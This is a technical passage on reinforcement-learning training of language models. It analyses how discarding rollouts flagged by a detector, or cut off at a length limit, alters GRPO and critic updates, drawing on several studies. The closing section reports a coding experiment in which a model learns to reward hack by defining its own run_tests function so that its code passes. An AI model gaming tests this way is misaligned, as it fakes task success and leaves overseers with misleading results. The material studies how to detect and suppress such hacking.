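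Suppose a policy samples sixteen rollouts for one programming problem. Twelve are hacks that earn a reward of 1, and the detector flags them all. Of the four kept rollouts, one solves the problem and earns 1, and three fail and earn 0. The advantages of these four depend on which rollouts are used to compute the mean and standard deviation.

| Mean | Standard deviation | Success | Each failure | Sum over the four |
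|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 (0.81) | All 16 (0.39) | +0.48 | −2.08 | −5.76 |
| Kept 4 (0.25) | Kept 4 (0.43) | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Kept 4 (0.25) | All 16 (0.39) | +1.92 | −0.64 | 0 |

Counting the hacks as successes, thirteen of the sixteen rollouts succeeded. An honest success then scores barely above average and an honest failure far below it, so training pushes each failure down more than four times as hard as it pushes each success up.

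A sum of −5.76 reduces the probability of whatever the four kept rollouts have in common, such as leaving the test function alone. If the mean is computed over only the kept rollouts, the effect on these shared features cancels out in every group.

All three combinations are in use. *MOA* (2025), which trains role-playing agents on several rewards at once, drops rollouts whose rewards conflict but computes both statistics from the full group. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) drops rollouts to save computation and computes both statistics from the rollouts it keeps. Ward and colleagues use the combination in the last row for the weights that stay in the model.

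### Own-sample shrinkage and lone survivors

Write N for the number of kept rollouts in a group of K. A kept rollout's own reward makes up 1/N of the kept-only mean, so

reward − kept mean = (1 − 1/N) × (reward − mean of the other kept rollouts).

In the example, the other three kept rollouts earned 0, so the successful one scored 1 higher. Its advantage before division by the standard deviation is only 0.75, which is that difference multiplied by 1 − 1/4.

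The other kept rollouts are independent of this one, and their expected mean is the kept average k. Across groups with N kept rollouts, the average update per kept rollout is therefore (1 − 1/N)∇k, which is the large-group result ∇k multiplied by a shrinkage factor. The learning rate can absorb the constant factor 1 − 1/K of a whole-group mean, but not 1 − 1/N, because N varies from group to group.

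When N is 1, the factor is zero. The only surviving sample's reward is also the group average, so its advantage is 0 whether or not it solved the problem. At a flag rate of 75%, about 5% of groups of sixteen have one survivor and 1% have none. At 90%, the figures are 33% and 19%, so more than half of all groups provide no learning signal.

Using the whole group's mean as the baseline can still give a lone surviving rollout an update, but if the other fifteen rollouts are hacks that earned 1, that update can only be negative. An honest success ties with the hacks and gets an advantage of 0, while an honest failure gets −3.87 after division by the standard deviation, which strongly discourages the group's only honest attempt.

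Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, ran into this shrinkage while training models to write fast GPU code over several turns. Some rollouts end early or are masked, so later turns have fewer valid rollouts to average. They corrected for it by using the leave-one-out mean, which multiplies each advantage by N/(N − 1). With an 8-billion-parameter model, at every turn the corrected version produced more kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the reference than the GRPO version did. The GRPO version stopped improving after about 200 steps. One training comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the turns with few valid rollouts.

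Their proof assumes that the average score among valid rollouts is zero, which is true if rollouts are dropped because of something before the current turn. If the mask depends on the current response, the average score isn't zero, and removing the shrinkage gives an unbiased gradient of the average reward among kept rollouts instead of the original reward.

Both results also assume that the detector evaluates each rollout separately. If a detector flags the two most suspicious rollouts in every group, whether it flags one rollout depends on the others. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that, when rewards have this kind of dependence and groups have more than two rollouts, the GRPO update may not be the gradient of any objective.

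### Dividing by a standard deviation

The exact factors above hold only if we don't divide by the standard deviation, which is estimated from the same few rewards. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that for ordinary GRPO the resulting error shrinks in proportion to one over the group size. When the statistics are computed only from kept samples, the error presumably depends on the number of kept samples instead.

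The extreme case is a group with only two survivors. If their rewards differ at all, the kept-only advantages are exactly +1 and −1. A trivial difference, such as 0.51 versus 0.50, then has as much effect as the difference between solving a problem (1) and failing it (0).

Taking the standard deviation from all sixteen rollouts avoids this but makes the honest rollouts' advantages depend on how many others hacked. Suppose eight of the sixteen are hacks and the honest rollouts are split evenly between successes and failures. With the mean taken only from the kept rollouts, the honest rollouts' advantages are ±1.15. If fourteen are hacks and the last two are one success and one failure, nearly all the rewards are 1, so the standard deviation falls from 0.43 to 0.24 and the advantages grow to ±2.07, even though half the honest rollouts succeed in both groups.

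A fixed divisor removes both effects. Feng and colleagues report that it also made training more stable on some difficult agent tasks, though they didn't discard samples in their experiments.

### How the divisor reweights prompts

The earlier weighting rule holds only for very large groups, where dividing by the original count weights each prompt by its kept share and dividing by the kept count weights all prompts equally. The table shows the average weight that the gradient of a prompt's kept average receives with sixteen rollouts per prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation.

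| Flag rate | Divide by 16 | Divide by kept count | Divide by kept count, leave-one-out mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Dividing by the original count gives a prompt with a 90% flag rate about a nineteenth of the weight of an unflagged prompt, roughly half of what the large-group formula predicts. Its weight is still less than a third of the unflagged prompt's when dividing by the kept count. The leave-one-out mean removes the shrinkage but can't help groups with fewer than two kept samples.

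If the flagged rollouts are hacks, the prompts that are easiest to hack get the least training on honest solutions. The imbalance grows during training if hacking spreads faster on some prompts than on others. Dividing by the number of kept rollouts in the whole batch doesn't correct the imbalance, because it rescales every prompt by the same amount.

Giving heavily flagged prompts more weight makes the update noisier. A group with two remaining samples can count as much as a group with sixteen, although its estimate uses an eighth as many samples.

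### A smaller effective batch

Keeping four rollouts out of sixteen roughly doubles the random error of a prompt's gradient, since the error falls with the square root of the sample size. It also makes the baseline noisier. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that when half of all responses succeed, the standard error of a leave-one-out baseline is 0.19 with eight rollouts and 0.13 with sixteen. The same formula gives 0.29 with four. Garg and colleagues point out that the group mean falls below the true average about half the time, which inflates every advantage in the group.

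Many prompts contribute nothing to the policy gradient even without a detector. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *From Absolute to Relative* that the share of prompts with both successes and failures fell below 40% late in training. Discarding flagged samples can remove the contrast from some of the remaining groups. Suppose a policy hacks on 75% of rollouts and solves the problem on a quarter of the rest. With kept-only statistics, 38% of groups of sixteen produce no policy gradient, because they have no survivors or their survivors all have equal rewards. With whole-group statistics, only 4% produce no gradient, but the additional groups that do produce one mostly contribute the push against honest failures described above.

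A penalty that scores hacks as failures leaves 36% of groups without a gradient, almost as many as discarding does. Honest successes are rare under this policy, and no treatment of the hacks can make up for that. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) notes that under such a penalty, a group made up entirely of caught hacks contributes no update, because every reward in it is the same.

Rollouts with zero advantage also shrink the update if they are counted in the divisor. *Selective Rollout* (2026) measured this with an agent that learned household tasks in a text simulation. Ending some rollouts early cut the share of zero-advantage rollouts in the gradient batch from about 40% to 28%. The share with nonzero advantage therefore rose from about 60% to 72%, which should make the gradient 1.2 times as long. The measured gradient was 1.16 times as long.

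### What a critic learns from kept rollouts

The state s is the prompt and the tokens so far, and V(s) is the critic's prediction of the final reward. If the advantage uses the full observed reward R, each token of a kept rollout gets an advantage of R − V(s), and each token of a discarded rollout gets no update.

When flagged rollouts are discarded from the policy update, the critic can either train on them or skip them too. A critic fitted to all rollouts estimates E[R | s], the average reward from state s onward, while one fitted only to kept rollouts estimates E[R | s, not flagged], the average reward given that no flag comes later. The second estimate does not reflect the risk of a flag at all. If an opening leads to a flag 99 times out of 100, the estimate is still the average reward of the 1 in 100 rollouts that avoid one.

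At each state, choosing the next token is a small policy gradient problem with V(s) as the baseline. The earlier derivation therefore applies with V(s) in place of b, and a discarded rollout has an implied reward of V(s). Since V(s) changes as the text grows, this implied reward changes from token to token, whereas with a group mean it is the same at every token.

For the critic fitted to kept rollouts, let k(s) be the kept average among continuations of s and q(s) the share of continuations that are kept. The expected update to the next-token choice at s is q(s)∇k(s), where the gradient covers only that choice. Each step improves the kept average as seen from its own state. Added up over all steps, this gives

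q∇k + Σ E[ (k − k(s)) ∇q(s) ],

where the sum runs over token positions and ∇q(s) again covers only the next token. The first term is the update from a kept-only group mean. The second appears because each token is compared with k(s) instead of k, and the average score of the kept tokens at s doesn't cancel. At promising states, where k(s) is above k, the second term pushes towards flags. It vanishes if the next token can't affect the chance of a flag, or if every state has the same kept average, but neither is likely for a language model.

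### The X and Y example with a critic

In the earlier example, the policy chooses X and Y equally often. The detector flags half of the X rollouts, and the other half earn 1. Y is never flagged and earns 0.8 on average. Suppose the policy could also learn to finish X without being flagged. The table compares three critics for this case. In every row, training discards the flagged rollouts from the policy update.

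| Critic fitted to | Value at the start | Value after choosing X | Choosing X, when kept | Choosing Y | Unflagged ending of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rollouts, flagged ones earn 0 | 0.65 | 0.50 | +0.35 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| All rollouts, flagged ones earn 1 | 0.90 | 1.00 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Kept rollouts only | 0.87 | 1.00 | +0.13 | −0.07 | 0 |

The last three columns are average advantages. Only half of the X rollouts are kept and contribute advantages, but all three critics still push the policy towards X. The critics differ most in the last column. If flagged rollouts earn 0, a critic fitted to all rollouts predicts 0.5 after the choice of X, so an unflagged ending gets an advantage of +0.5. The critic fitted to kept rollouts predicts 1, so an unflagged ending gets an advantage of 0. Training with that critic doesn't teach the policy how to avoid flags, even if the policy could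 learn to.

A group mean over only the kept rollouts would do better. It also gives +0.133 to the tokens that end X without a flag, and this offsetting push held the flag rate constant in the table of choices. With the critic fitted to kept rollouts, the push towards X remains but the offsetting push disappears, so the flag rate rises.

This update isn't the gradient of any objective. Its push towards X gets stronger as flags on X become rarer, so an objective with this gradient would also have to reward making those flags rarer, which the update never does. The kept average, for example, improves when X ends in fewer flags, so this update can't be its gradient.

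### Why the critic may not see a rollout's own flag

A baseline must be independent of the next token, and a rollout's own flag isn't, because that token affects whether the rollout is flagged. After the choice of X, a critic given the flag as an input would predict 1 for unflagged rollouts and 0 for flagged ones that earn 0. These predictions would be exactly right, so every advantage would be zero and the policy couldn't learn which ending is better.

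If flagged rollouts always earn the same reward, showing the critic the flag and discarding nothing gives exactly the same update as discarding flagged rollouts from both the policy update and the critic's training. This is because the flagged rollouts have zero advantage, and the others are compared with the average reward of unflagged rollouts from the same state.

A critic may use the flags of the other rollouts in the group, since the policy samples them independently. Venkatraman and colleagues gave a critic the other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, which improved training on a program-reasoning task.

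Dropping samples or tokens is also harmless if the choice of what to drop doesn't depend on what the policy wrote. *PS-PPO* (2026) draws a random cutoff for each rollout, trains only on the tokens before it, and divides each token's contribution by its chance of being included. Because the cutoff doesn't depend on the response, the expected update is the same as for the full text. When Xu and colleagues select rollouts at random, the expected update is likewise the same as for plain GRPO on a smaller group.

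### Experiments with critics and discarded rollouts

In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) directly compared three treatments of responses cut off at the length limit: keeping them everywhere, removing them from the policy update only, and removing them from both the policy update and the critic's training. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 200 coding problems with graded scores and a limit of 32,768 tokens.

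With cut-off rollouts removed from both updates, the reward among finished responses rose, but the share of cut-off responses approached 100%, so the overall reward stayed low. Without any removal, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Removing cut-off rollouts from only the policy update gave the highest overall reward and fewer cut-off responses, though the reward still dropped sharply near step 160.

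Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on competition mathematics with an 8,192-token limit. Removing flagged samples from both again led to more cut-off responses and worse overall scores. The run that removed them only from the policy update kept pace with the run without removal at first but later collapsed. The comparison had one run per treatment on each task, and in a separate check on the coding task, two of three runs with policy-only removal collapsed. The rise in cut-off responses after removal from both is therefore better supported than any ranking of the other two treatments.

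Their explanation is that removal from both optimizes the reward conditional on finishing. They derive this for whole responses and note that it need not hold token by token. The explanation also doesn't account for the size of the effect, since optimizing the average reward of the kept samples creates no direct push towards the limit. Survivorship bias could create one if longer attempts score better when they finish, and so could the second term in the formula above, which favours flags at promising states. The experiment didn't separate these causes.

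Removing rollouts from both the policy and critic updates isn't always harmful. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026) scores rollouts by their estimated value for training and excludes those with negative scores from the whole PPO update. On two small grid-world navigation tasks, with five seeds each, this made training faster and the final policies better. Because the rule selects rollouts by their usefulness for training, it may avoid the kind of systematic gap that a length limit leaves in the critic's data.

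No one appears to have published the same test for discarded reward hacks, and the derivation predicts that the best choice of critic would be different. Suppose that after opening the test file, a policy hacks half the time and earns 1, while its honest attempts average 0.4. A critic fitted to all rollouts predicts 0.7, so the honest attempts have an average advantage of −0.3 and lose probability to the hacks. A critic fitted only to kept rollouts predicts 0.4, so the average advantage is 0 and this push disappears. A critic fitted to all rollouts, but with the hacks scored as 0, predicts 0.2. The honest attempts then have an average advantage of 0.2 and gain probability from the hacks, even though no hack enters the policy update.

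## Responses cut off at the length limit

A length limit gives the cleanest test of the derivation, because the sampling code detects without error whether a rollout ended by itself or ran out of tokens. It is still unclear what reward a cut-off rollout should get.

A response cut off at the length limit usually gets no reward, even if its reasoning is sound and it stops one line short of finishing. The update then makes the sound steps less likely along with everything else in the response. Developers began discarding cut-off responses to prevent this.

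### DAPO's overlong filtering

Later work mostly takes the practice from *DAPO* (2025), which calls it overlong filtering. *DAPO* trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on mathematics problems with GRPO, and at first penalized cut-off rollouts. Masking the loss of those rollouts instead made training much more stable and raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, from 30 to 36.

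The team made this change first and then added four others, and the five together raised the score to 50. The six-point gain was therefore measured against a plain GRPO run that had several other faults, and the same filter might add less to a run with fewer faults.

DAPO calculates advantages using the mean and standard deviation of the whole group. If the filter only masks the loss afterwards, as the description suggests, the cut-off responses still count toward the baseline. By the derivation, training then still pushes the policy away from the length limit, but more weakly.

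The team then restored some of the pressure against long responses. Their "soft overlong punishment" deducts nothing from responses of up to 16,384 tokens. Beyond that, the deduction grows steadily to 1 at 20,480 tokens, where generation stops. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5 instead of 1. Adding this penalty raised the score from 38 to 41. The penalty also applies to long responses that finish before the limit, which a filter on cut-off responses doesn't affect.

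### The Skywork ablation

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment closest to the earlier worked example. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate a larger model's long reasoning. They raised the length limit in stages, starting with 8K tokens in Stage I. At the start of their main run, about 40% of responses hit that limit, the same share as in the worked example.

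The main run discarded nothing and scored cut-off responses as 0. Overall accuracy on the training problems rose from the start, but accuracy among finished responses fell sharply for about 100 steps and then recovered slightly. He and colleagues explain this with an identity that holds for each prompt:

overall accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy among those that finish.

Training can raise the share of responses that finish within the length limit, or it can improve the finished responses. For the first 100 steps it mainly raised the share that finished, and it improved the finished responses only later.

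Their plots use the label "clip ratio" for the share of responses cut off at the length limit. In most papers on PPO and GRPO, that phrase means the share of tokens whose importance ratio hits the clipping bound. A reader who assumes the usual meaning will misread the main result as a finding about step sizes.

To make training work on accuracy within the limit instead of on shortening responses, He and colleagues tried discarding. They compared three versions of Stage I, each with 256 prompts per batch, 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL term:

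- **No mask.** Cut-off rollouts earn 0 and stay in the update.
- **Masked before the group statistics.** Cut-off rollouts have an advantage of 0, and the mean and standard deviation come from finished rollouts only. This is discarding with a kept-only baseline.
- **Masked after the group statistics.** Cut-off rollouts have an advantage of 0, but their rewards still count in the mean and standard deviation. This is discarding with a whole-group baseline.

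The report gives the results as curves. The table lists them next to the pushes calculated earlier for a policy whose responses are 30% right, 30% wrong and 40% cut off at the length limit.

| Version | Calculated push on cut-off responses | Cut-off share | Accuracy among finished | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −0.30 | fell | fell sharply at first | rose |
| Whole-group baseline | −0.12 | between the other two | fell sharply at first | rose |
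| Kept-only baseline | 0 | climbed steadily | rose | fell |

The versions' shares of cut-off responses follow the same order as in the calculation. The version with the strongest push away from the limit shortened responses fastest, and the whole-group version was second fastest of the three. The two masked versions differed only in which rollouts went into the mean and standard deviation, so the difference in their results is good evidence that the choice of group statistics changes what the policy learns. The mean is the more likely cause, because the standard deviation only rescales the advantages within a group.

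With a kept-only baseline, though, the calculation predicts no push in either direction, yet the cut-off share rose, so something else moved the policy towards the limit. One candidate is survivorship bias, since longer attempts may score better when they finish. Another is the entropy bonus, a term He and colleagues add to the loss to make token choices more random whenever they become too predictable. As they write the loss, a mask sets only the advantage to zero, so the entropy term still acts on the cut-off rollouts. The reward does not counteract it there, and more random text may also take longer to reach an end.

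The calculation also fails to reproduce the early fall in accuracy among finished responses. In the table model, correct answers become more likely relative to wrong ones under all three treatments, so this accuracy should always rise. The results probably differ because the plotted accuracy pools many prompts. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. At first, 10% of responses to easy problems hit the limit, and 80% of the finished ones are right. For hard problems, 70% hit the limit, and 20% of the finished ones are right. The policy then learns to write shorter responses, so that no easy responses and only 10% of hard ones hit the limit. Even if accuracy among finished responses stays the same for each kind of problem, the pooled accuracy falls from 65% to about 52%, because hard problems now make up a larger share of the finished responses.

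| | Cut-off share | Accuracy among finished | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 65% | 39% |
| After | 5% | 52% | 49% |

Accuracy among finished responses drops by 13 points because many more of them now answer hard problems. The policy has become no worse at either kind of problem. Read from bottom to top, the same table resembles the kept-only version. The cut-off share and accuracy among finished responses both rise while overall accuracy falls, with no improvement in reasoning.

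The benchmark results fit that interpretation. When He and colleagues tested the three models on AIME 2024 with a 32K limit, which few responses reach, all three had the same accuracy, without the gain that the kept-only version had shown in training.

The report calls the result of training only on kept samples "a form of reward hacking". The update was designed to improve accuracy among finished responses, and that accuracy rose while overall accuracy, which the developers actually wanted to improve, fell. No single response exploited the scoring, since cut-off responses received no reward and contributed nothing to the update.

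He and colleagues suggest that the lack of improvement at 32K came instead from a smaller effective batch, because fewer responses were left to learn from as more hit the limit. The smaller batch probably contributed. Cut-off responses are the longest in the batch, so masking them removes a larger share of the tokens than of the responses. If 40% of responses hit the limit and the rest average half that length, the mask removes 57% of the tokens.

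Batch size can't be the whole explanation, however. In a separate experiment with the same starting model, He and colleagues used 1,024 rollouts per batch and reached an AIME 2024 accuracy of about 60%. The full batch here held 4,096, so more than three quarters of them would have to hit the limit to leave fewer usable rollouts than that. A smaller batch also makes the update noisier without favouring long responses, so it doesn't explain why the cut-off share rose.

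The final Skywork recipe has no mask. After Stage I of the main run, the 7-billion-parameter math model was about as accurate on AIME 2024 as its starting model, but its responses averaged 5.4K tokens instead of 12.5K. Response length and accuracy both increased when later stages raised the limit, so penalizing long responses early on, including sound ones, had done no lasting damage.

### Results at other length limits

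Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, tested overlong filtering at every stage of a similar recipe and disagree with Skywork about the first stage. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, raising the length limit from 8K to 16K, 24K and finally 32K tokens. At each stage they trained with and without the filter from the same starting model, then tested both versions on AIME with a 32K limit.

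| Stage | Limit in training | Effect of discarding cut-off rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8K | clear benefit |
| 2 | 16K | smaller benefit |
| 3 | 24K | about equal |
| 4 | 32K | worse |

About 30% of responses hit the 8K limit at the start of training. Liu, Yang and colleagues argue that scoring so many as failures adds a lot of noise, which fades as the limit rises. In the last stage, penalizing truncated responses becomes better than discarding them, because a penalized model learns to fit its reasoning into 32K tokens.

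The disagreement may come from the training problems. Both teams tested an 8K limit on models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rules out model size and the limit as explanations. For the 8K stage, Liu, Yang and colleagues chose fairly easy questions, most of which DeepSeek-R1, the large model that supplied their training examples, answers in 2K to 4K tokens. A group of rollouts for such a question probably still contains several finished solutions to reinforce after the filter removes the cut-off ones. Skywork's main recipe trains on harder problems, for which a finished response is more likely to be hasty and the filter leaves less to learn from.

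Agentica's *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, the public description of a 14-billion-parameter coding model, credits overlong filtering with letting a model trained at 32K tokens use 64K. The last stage is also relevant to this claim. The scores below are from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

| Limit when tested | Starting model | DeepCoder |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 50.2 | 45.6 |
| 32K | 53.0 | 57.9 |
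| 64K | 53.0 | 60.6 |

Unlike the model it started from, DeepCoder scores higher when the length limit is raised. But no version was trained without the filter, so the gain could come from the rest of the training. At the 16K limit (first row), DeepCoder scores 4.6 points below the starting model, which Agentica attributes to DeepCoder's longer responses being cut off.

Liu, Yang and colleagues had the missing comparison for their own model, and they dispute the claim.

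| Test | With filter, 32K | With filter, 64K | Without filter, 32K | Without filter, 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 48.0 | 48.7 |

The model trained without the filter scores higher on every test at both lengths, but the AIME differences are small. The same paper reports a random error of 0.7 points for one AIME 2024 score, so a gap of 0.6 points at 64K is weak evidence. The gap of about 3 points on LiveCodeBench v6 is stronger evidence.

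The table also partly supports Agentica. Raising the limit from 32K to 64K helps the filtered model more than the unfiltered one on three of the four tests. On AIME 2025, for example, the filtered model gains 2.2 points and the unfiltered model gains 1.3. Filtering does seem to produce a model that makes better use of a longer limit, but the extra gain wasn't enough to bring its scores level with the unfiltered model's.

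A third comparison also shows that the limit matters. In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, one straight from pretraining and one already tuned to follow instructions. Discarding cut-off responses helped substantially with an 8K limit but hardly at all with a 20K limit.

Many of the responses cut off at the 20K limit had fallen into repetition and showed no sign of ending. At 8K, more of the cut-off responses were extended reasoning that hadn't gone wrong. A short limit therefore cuts off many responses worth protecting, while a long one mostly cuts off failures.

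Two findings by Liu, Liu and colleagues fit the derivation less well. With the 20K limit, discarding cut-off responses led to longer responses, as expected, but with the 8K limit it led to shorter ones, the opposite of the Skywork result. They also found that endless repetition made up a growing share of the cut-off responses in ordinary training of the instruction-tuned model, but a small, stable share when they discarded cut-off responses. They infer that discarding helps the model learn when to stop. But discarding could also lower this share by letting more sound but slow reasoning run into the limit, even if the number of endless loops stayed the same.

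### Longer responses, and the limits of batch size

In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues study partial masking with a 4-billion-parameter coding model. They mask a cut-off response only if it isn't wrong (an unfinished answer doesn't count as wrong), its last 128 tokens don't repeat the previous 128, and a random draw selects it. The draw sets the masking rate. The group mean still includes the rewards of masked responses, so this is a whole-group baseline.

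Higher masking rates made responses lengthen faster and settle closer to the length limit. With heavy masking, accuracy climbed quickly to an early peak and then declined, while lighter masking led to longer improvement and a higher peak. The conditional version ended with higher accuracy than either no masking or complete masking.

The early peak makes sense if longer reasoning helps until responses reach the length limit. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that extra length can hurt even without a tight limit. They trained many policies with different length penalties, and accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. One 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 when its responses averaged about 6.6K tokens, but 19.5% when it was trained without a penalty and its responses averaged more than 12K.

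Li and colleagues found that masking 30% of cut-off responses lengthened responses about as fast as masking all of them. The direct push can't be the only cause. If a share ρ of cut-off responses is masked and the rest earn 0, the average implied reward of a cut-off response is ρ times the baseline. In the worked example, masking 30% of them should therefore weaken the push only from −0.30 to about −0.25, compared with −0.12 under full masking. Perhaps even that small change lets correct long responses drive the lengthening, at a pace that no longer depends on the masking rate.

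Masking also reduced the diversity of responses, and more masking reduced it faster. Diversity here is the number of distinct four-token sequences in eight responses to the same problem, divided by the total number of four-token sequences in them. Longer texts tend to repeat more phrases, so the added length may explain some of this decline.

Training only on the shortest responses can also make a model's responses longer. An earlier method, group filtered policy optimization, samples a large group of responses and trains on a selected subset. Its developers reported shorter outputs. Nohara and colleagues tried to reproduce this result by sampling sixteen responses per problem and keeping the eight shortest, but on both models they tested, responses grew longer than in ordinary training. They hypothesize that the filter removes long wrong answers from the update, so training doesn't discourage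 them. This is the same mechanism as with cut-off responses, although the detector here compares responses with one another.

Their training log at first showed the opposite, because the code averaged the length after removing the longer half.

Ordinary training, with no mask, instead pushes responses to be shorter. *PAEC* (2026), a study of a different training method, reports that about a tenth of responses hit the limit at first and that this share quickly fell and stayed low. It suggests that the limit selects against long responses, since the verifier can't reward a response with no final answer.

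Discarding can also leave too little to learn from. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run on a small cluster that followed common advice to mask cut-off responses. Many of the model's normal, useful responses were longer than the limit, so masking removed most of each batch. Each group had too few responses left for their rewards to differ, and learning stalled without any error message. The remedy was to raise the limit so that good responses could finish. Verma gives no figure for the share of responses cut off, so the account doesn't establish how large that share must be before learning stalls.

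*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports instability at a much lower share of cut-off responses. With 768 responses per batch, training typically became unstable when 10% to 15% of them hit the limit, and it didn't recover without intervention. Runs with 2,048 responses per batch stayed stable with up to about 7% of responses cut off. The paper's explanation is again the effective batch size, which counts only finished responses.

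Removing 15% of the smaller batch's 768 responses leaves 653, which increases the random error of the update by about 8%. That increase is probably too small to explain the collapse. A rising cut-off share may instead be an early sign that the policy is degrading, for instance by producing repetitive text, or it may reflect a systematic push towards the limit. The larger batch also had a lower cut-off share, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size.

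### When discarding helps

Much of the disagreement is about u, the chance that a cut-off response would have reached a correct answer with more room. If the limit exists only to save compute during training, the response should get a reward of u. Scoring it as a failure gives it 0. Discarding it in effect gives it the baseline, which in the worked example is 0.3 for the whole group and 0.5 for the kept responses. The table shows how much each treatment overvalues or undervalues the response.

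| Chance of success with more room (u) | Scored 0 | Discarded, whole-group baseline | Discarded, kept-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.05 | +0.25 | +0.45 |
| 25% | −0.25 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| 45% | −0.45 | −0.15 | +0.05 |

In this example, scoring cut-off responses as 0 is the most accurate treatment when u is below 15%. Discarding them with a whole-group baseline is most accurate between 15% and 40%, and discarding them with a kept-only baseline is most accurate above 40%. If the limit will also apply after deployment, scoring them as 0 is right, because an unfinished response is worth 0 to the user however it might have ended.

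This explains most of the pattern by length. With an 8K limit, many cut-off responses are ordinary reasoning in progress, so u is fairly high and discarding can help. With a limit of 20K or more, a larger share are loops. When Nohara and colleagues doubled the limit from 32K to 64K, the share of responses that hit it hardly changed, so most of those that ran past 32K weren't close to finishing. Discarding them protects little good reasoning and removes a useful warning. Discarding did harm in the final stage of AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, which used the same 32K limit as the main tests.

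Skywork fits the table less neatly. Its starting model averaged 12.5K tokens on AIME problems, so an 8K limit must have cut off many responses that were on course for a correct answer. According to the table, discarding them should have helped. But u reflects only the long response as the policy currently writes it, not whether a shorter one would do. The Skywork model learned to reach about the same accuracy with fewer than half the tokens. Undervaluing a sound long response does little harm if the policy can replace it with a sound short one.

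Some problems may have no short solution, and a strict limit could then do lasting harm. Li and colleagues found that models trained with a very short limit wrote shorter and less varied responses even after the limit rose, and that the damage was worse the longer the models had trained under the short limit. Skywork's models, however, recovered when the limit went from 8K to 16K. The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't establish how short a limit must be to cause lasting harm.

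When 2% of responses hit the length limit, the three treatments give nearly the same update, but at 30% or 40% the choice between them changes the course of training. If the share of cut-off responses might climb, discarding them with a whole-group baseline is safer, because the pressure that remains under that baseline grows with the share.

Discarding cut-off responses can help for longer when most responses are much shorter than the limit, because the policy can lengthen them and improve for some time before many run over. When responses are already close to the limit, the same lengthening soon loses more finished answers than it gains, as it did in the Skywork run and in the PPO experiments of Zhou and colleagues, where the cut-off share approached 100%. Raising the limit at the next stage gives responses room to grow again, which may be why discarding did well in the early stages of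 AceReason-Nemotron 1.1 and badly in the last.

A developer can measure u directly by letting a sample of cut-off responses continue past the limit and scoring the results. The developer can also make every response finish. The recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* interrupts long reasoning at a random point between 10K and 12K tokens by inserting a message that time is up. The model then has about 2K tokens to write its answer. Far fewer responses end without an answer, and the verifier can score what the model wrote. Replacing the interruption with a length penalty brought no improvement. Scores from interrupted responses don't fully measure the value of slow reasoning, because a model whose reasoning is sound but unfinished may still have to guess.

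## Reward hacks removed from a coding run

Unlike cut-off responses, reward hacks receive as much reward as honest solutions, and outside a controlled experiment they have to be identified with a detector that can make mistakes.

Wong and colleagues twice tested discarding samples flagged as reward hacks. Their preliminary runs of December 2025 used three random seeds per treatment, and the full study of November 2026 used ten. Discarding with a perfect detector looked almost as good as a penalty in the preliminary runs, but proved unreliable in the full study.

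### The task and the training

Both sets of runs train Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests will evaluate the solution. If a response defines its own run_tests, the scorer uses that definition instead of the real one. The prompt doesn't mention this or encourage hacking.

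A response earns 0.5 if its code compiles and another 3 if it passes whichever tests end up running. The table assumes that the code compiles.

| Response | Overwrites the tests | Passes the true tests | Reward | Perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | no | yes | 3.5 | keeps |
| Incorrect | no | no | 0.5 | keeps |
| Reward hack | yes, and passes its own | no | 3.5 | flags |
| Failed attempt | yes, but fails its own | no | 0.5 | keeps |
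| Correct with overwrite | yes, and passes its own | yes | 3.5 | keeps |

Before training, the model solved about 20% of the training problems and overwrote the tests, in a successful or failed hack, on 0.09% of responses. In the 2025 runs without any intervention, hacking increased sharply after 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked on 79% of test responses, and on another 14% they solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway. The evaluation used other names for the test function, so the models hadn't just memorized one name.

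Training used GRPO on fresh rollouts for 200 steps in 2025 and 400 in 2026. The model wrote no reasoning before its answer. The 2026 code discarded flagged rollouts as described earlier. It computed group statistics from only the kept rollouts and left the KL term in, so the policy gradient did not directly raise or lower the probability of a discarded hack.

### Discarding with perfect labels

In 2025, models still hacked on 0.9% of test responses after training that used perfect labels to discard hacks. Penalizing hacks using the same labels brought the rate to about 0%. The difference was small, but during training the hack rate rose slowly in the discarding runs and barely changed in the penalty runs.

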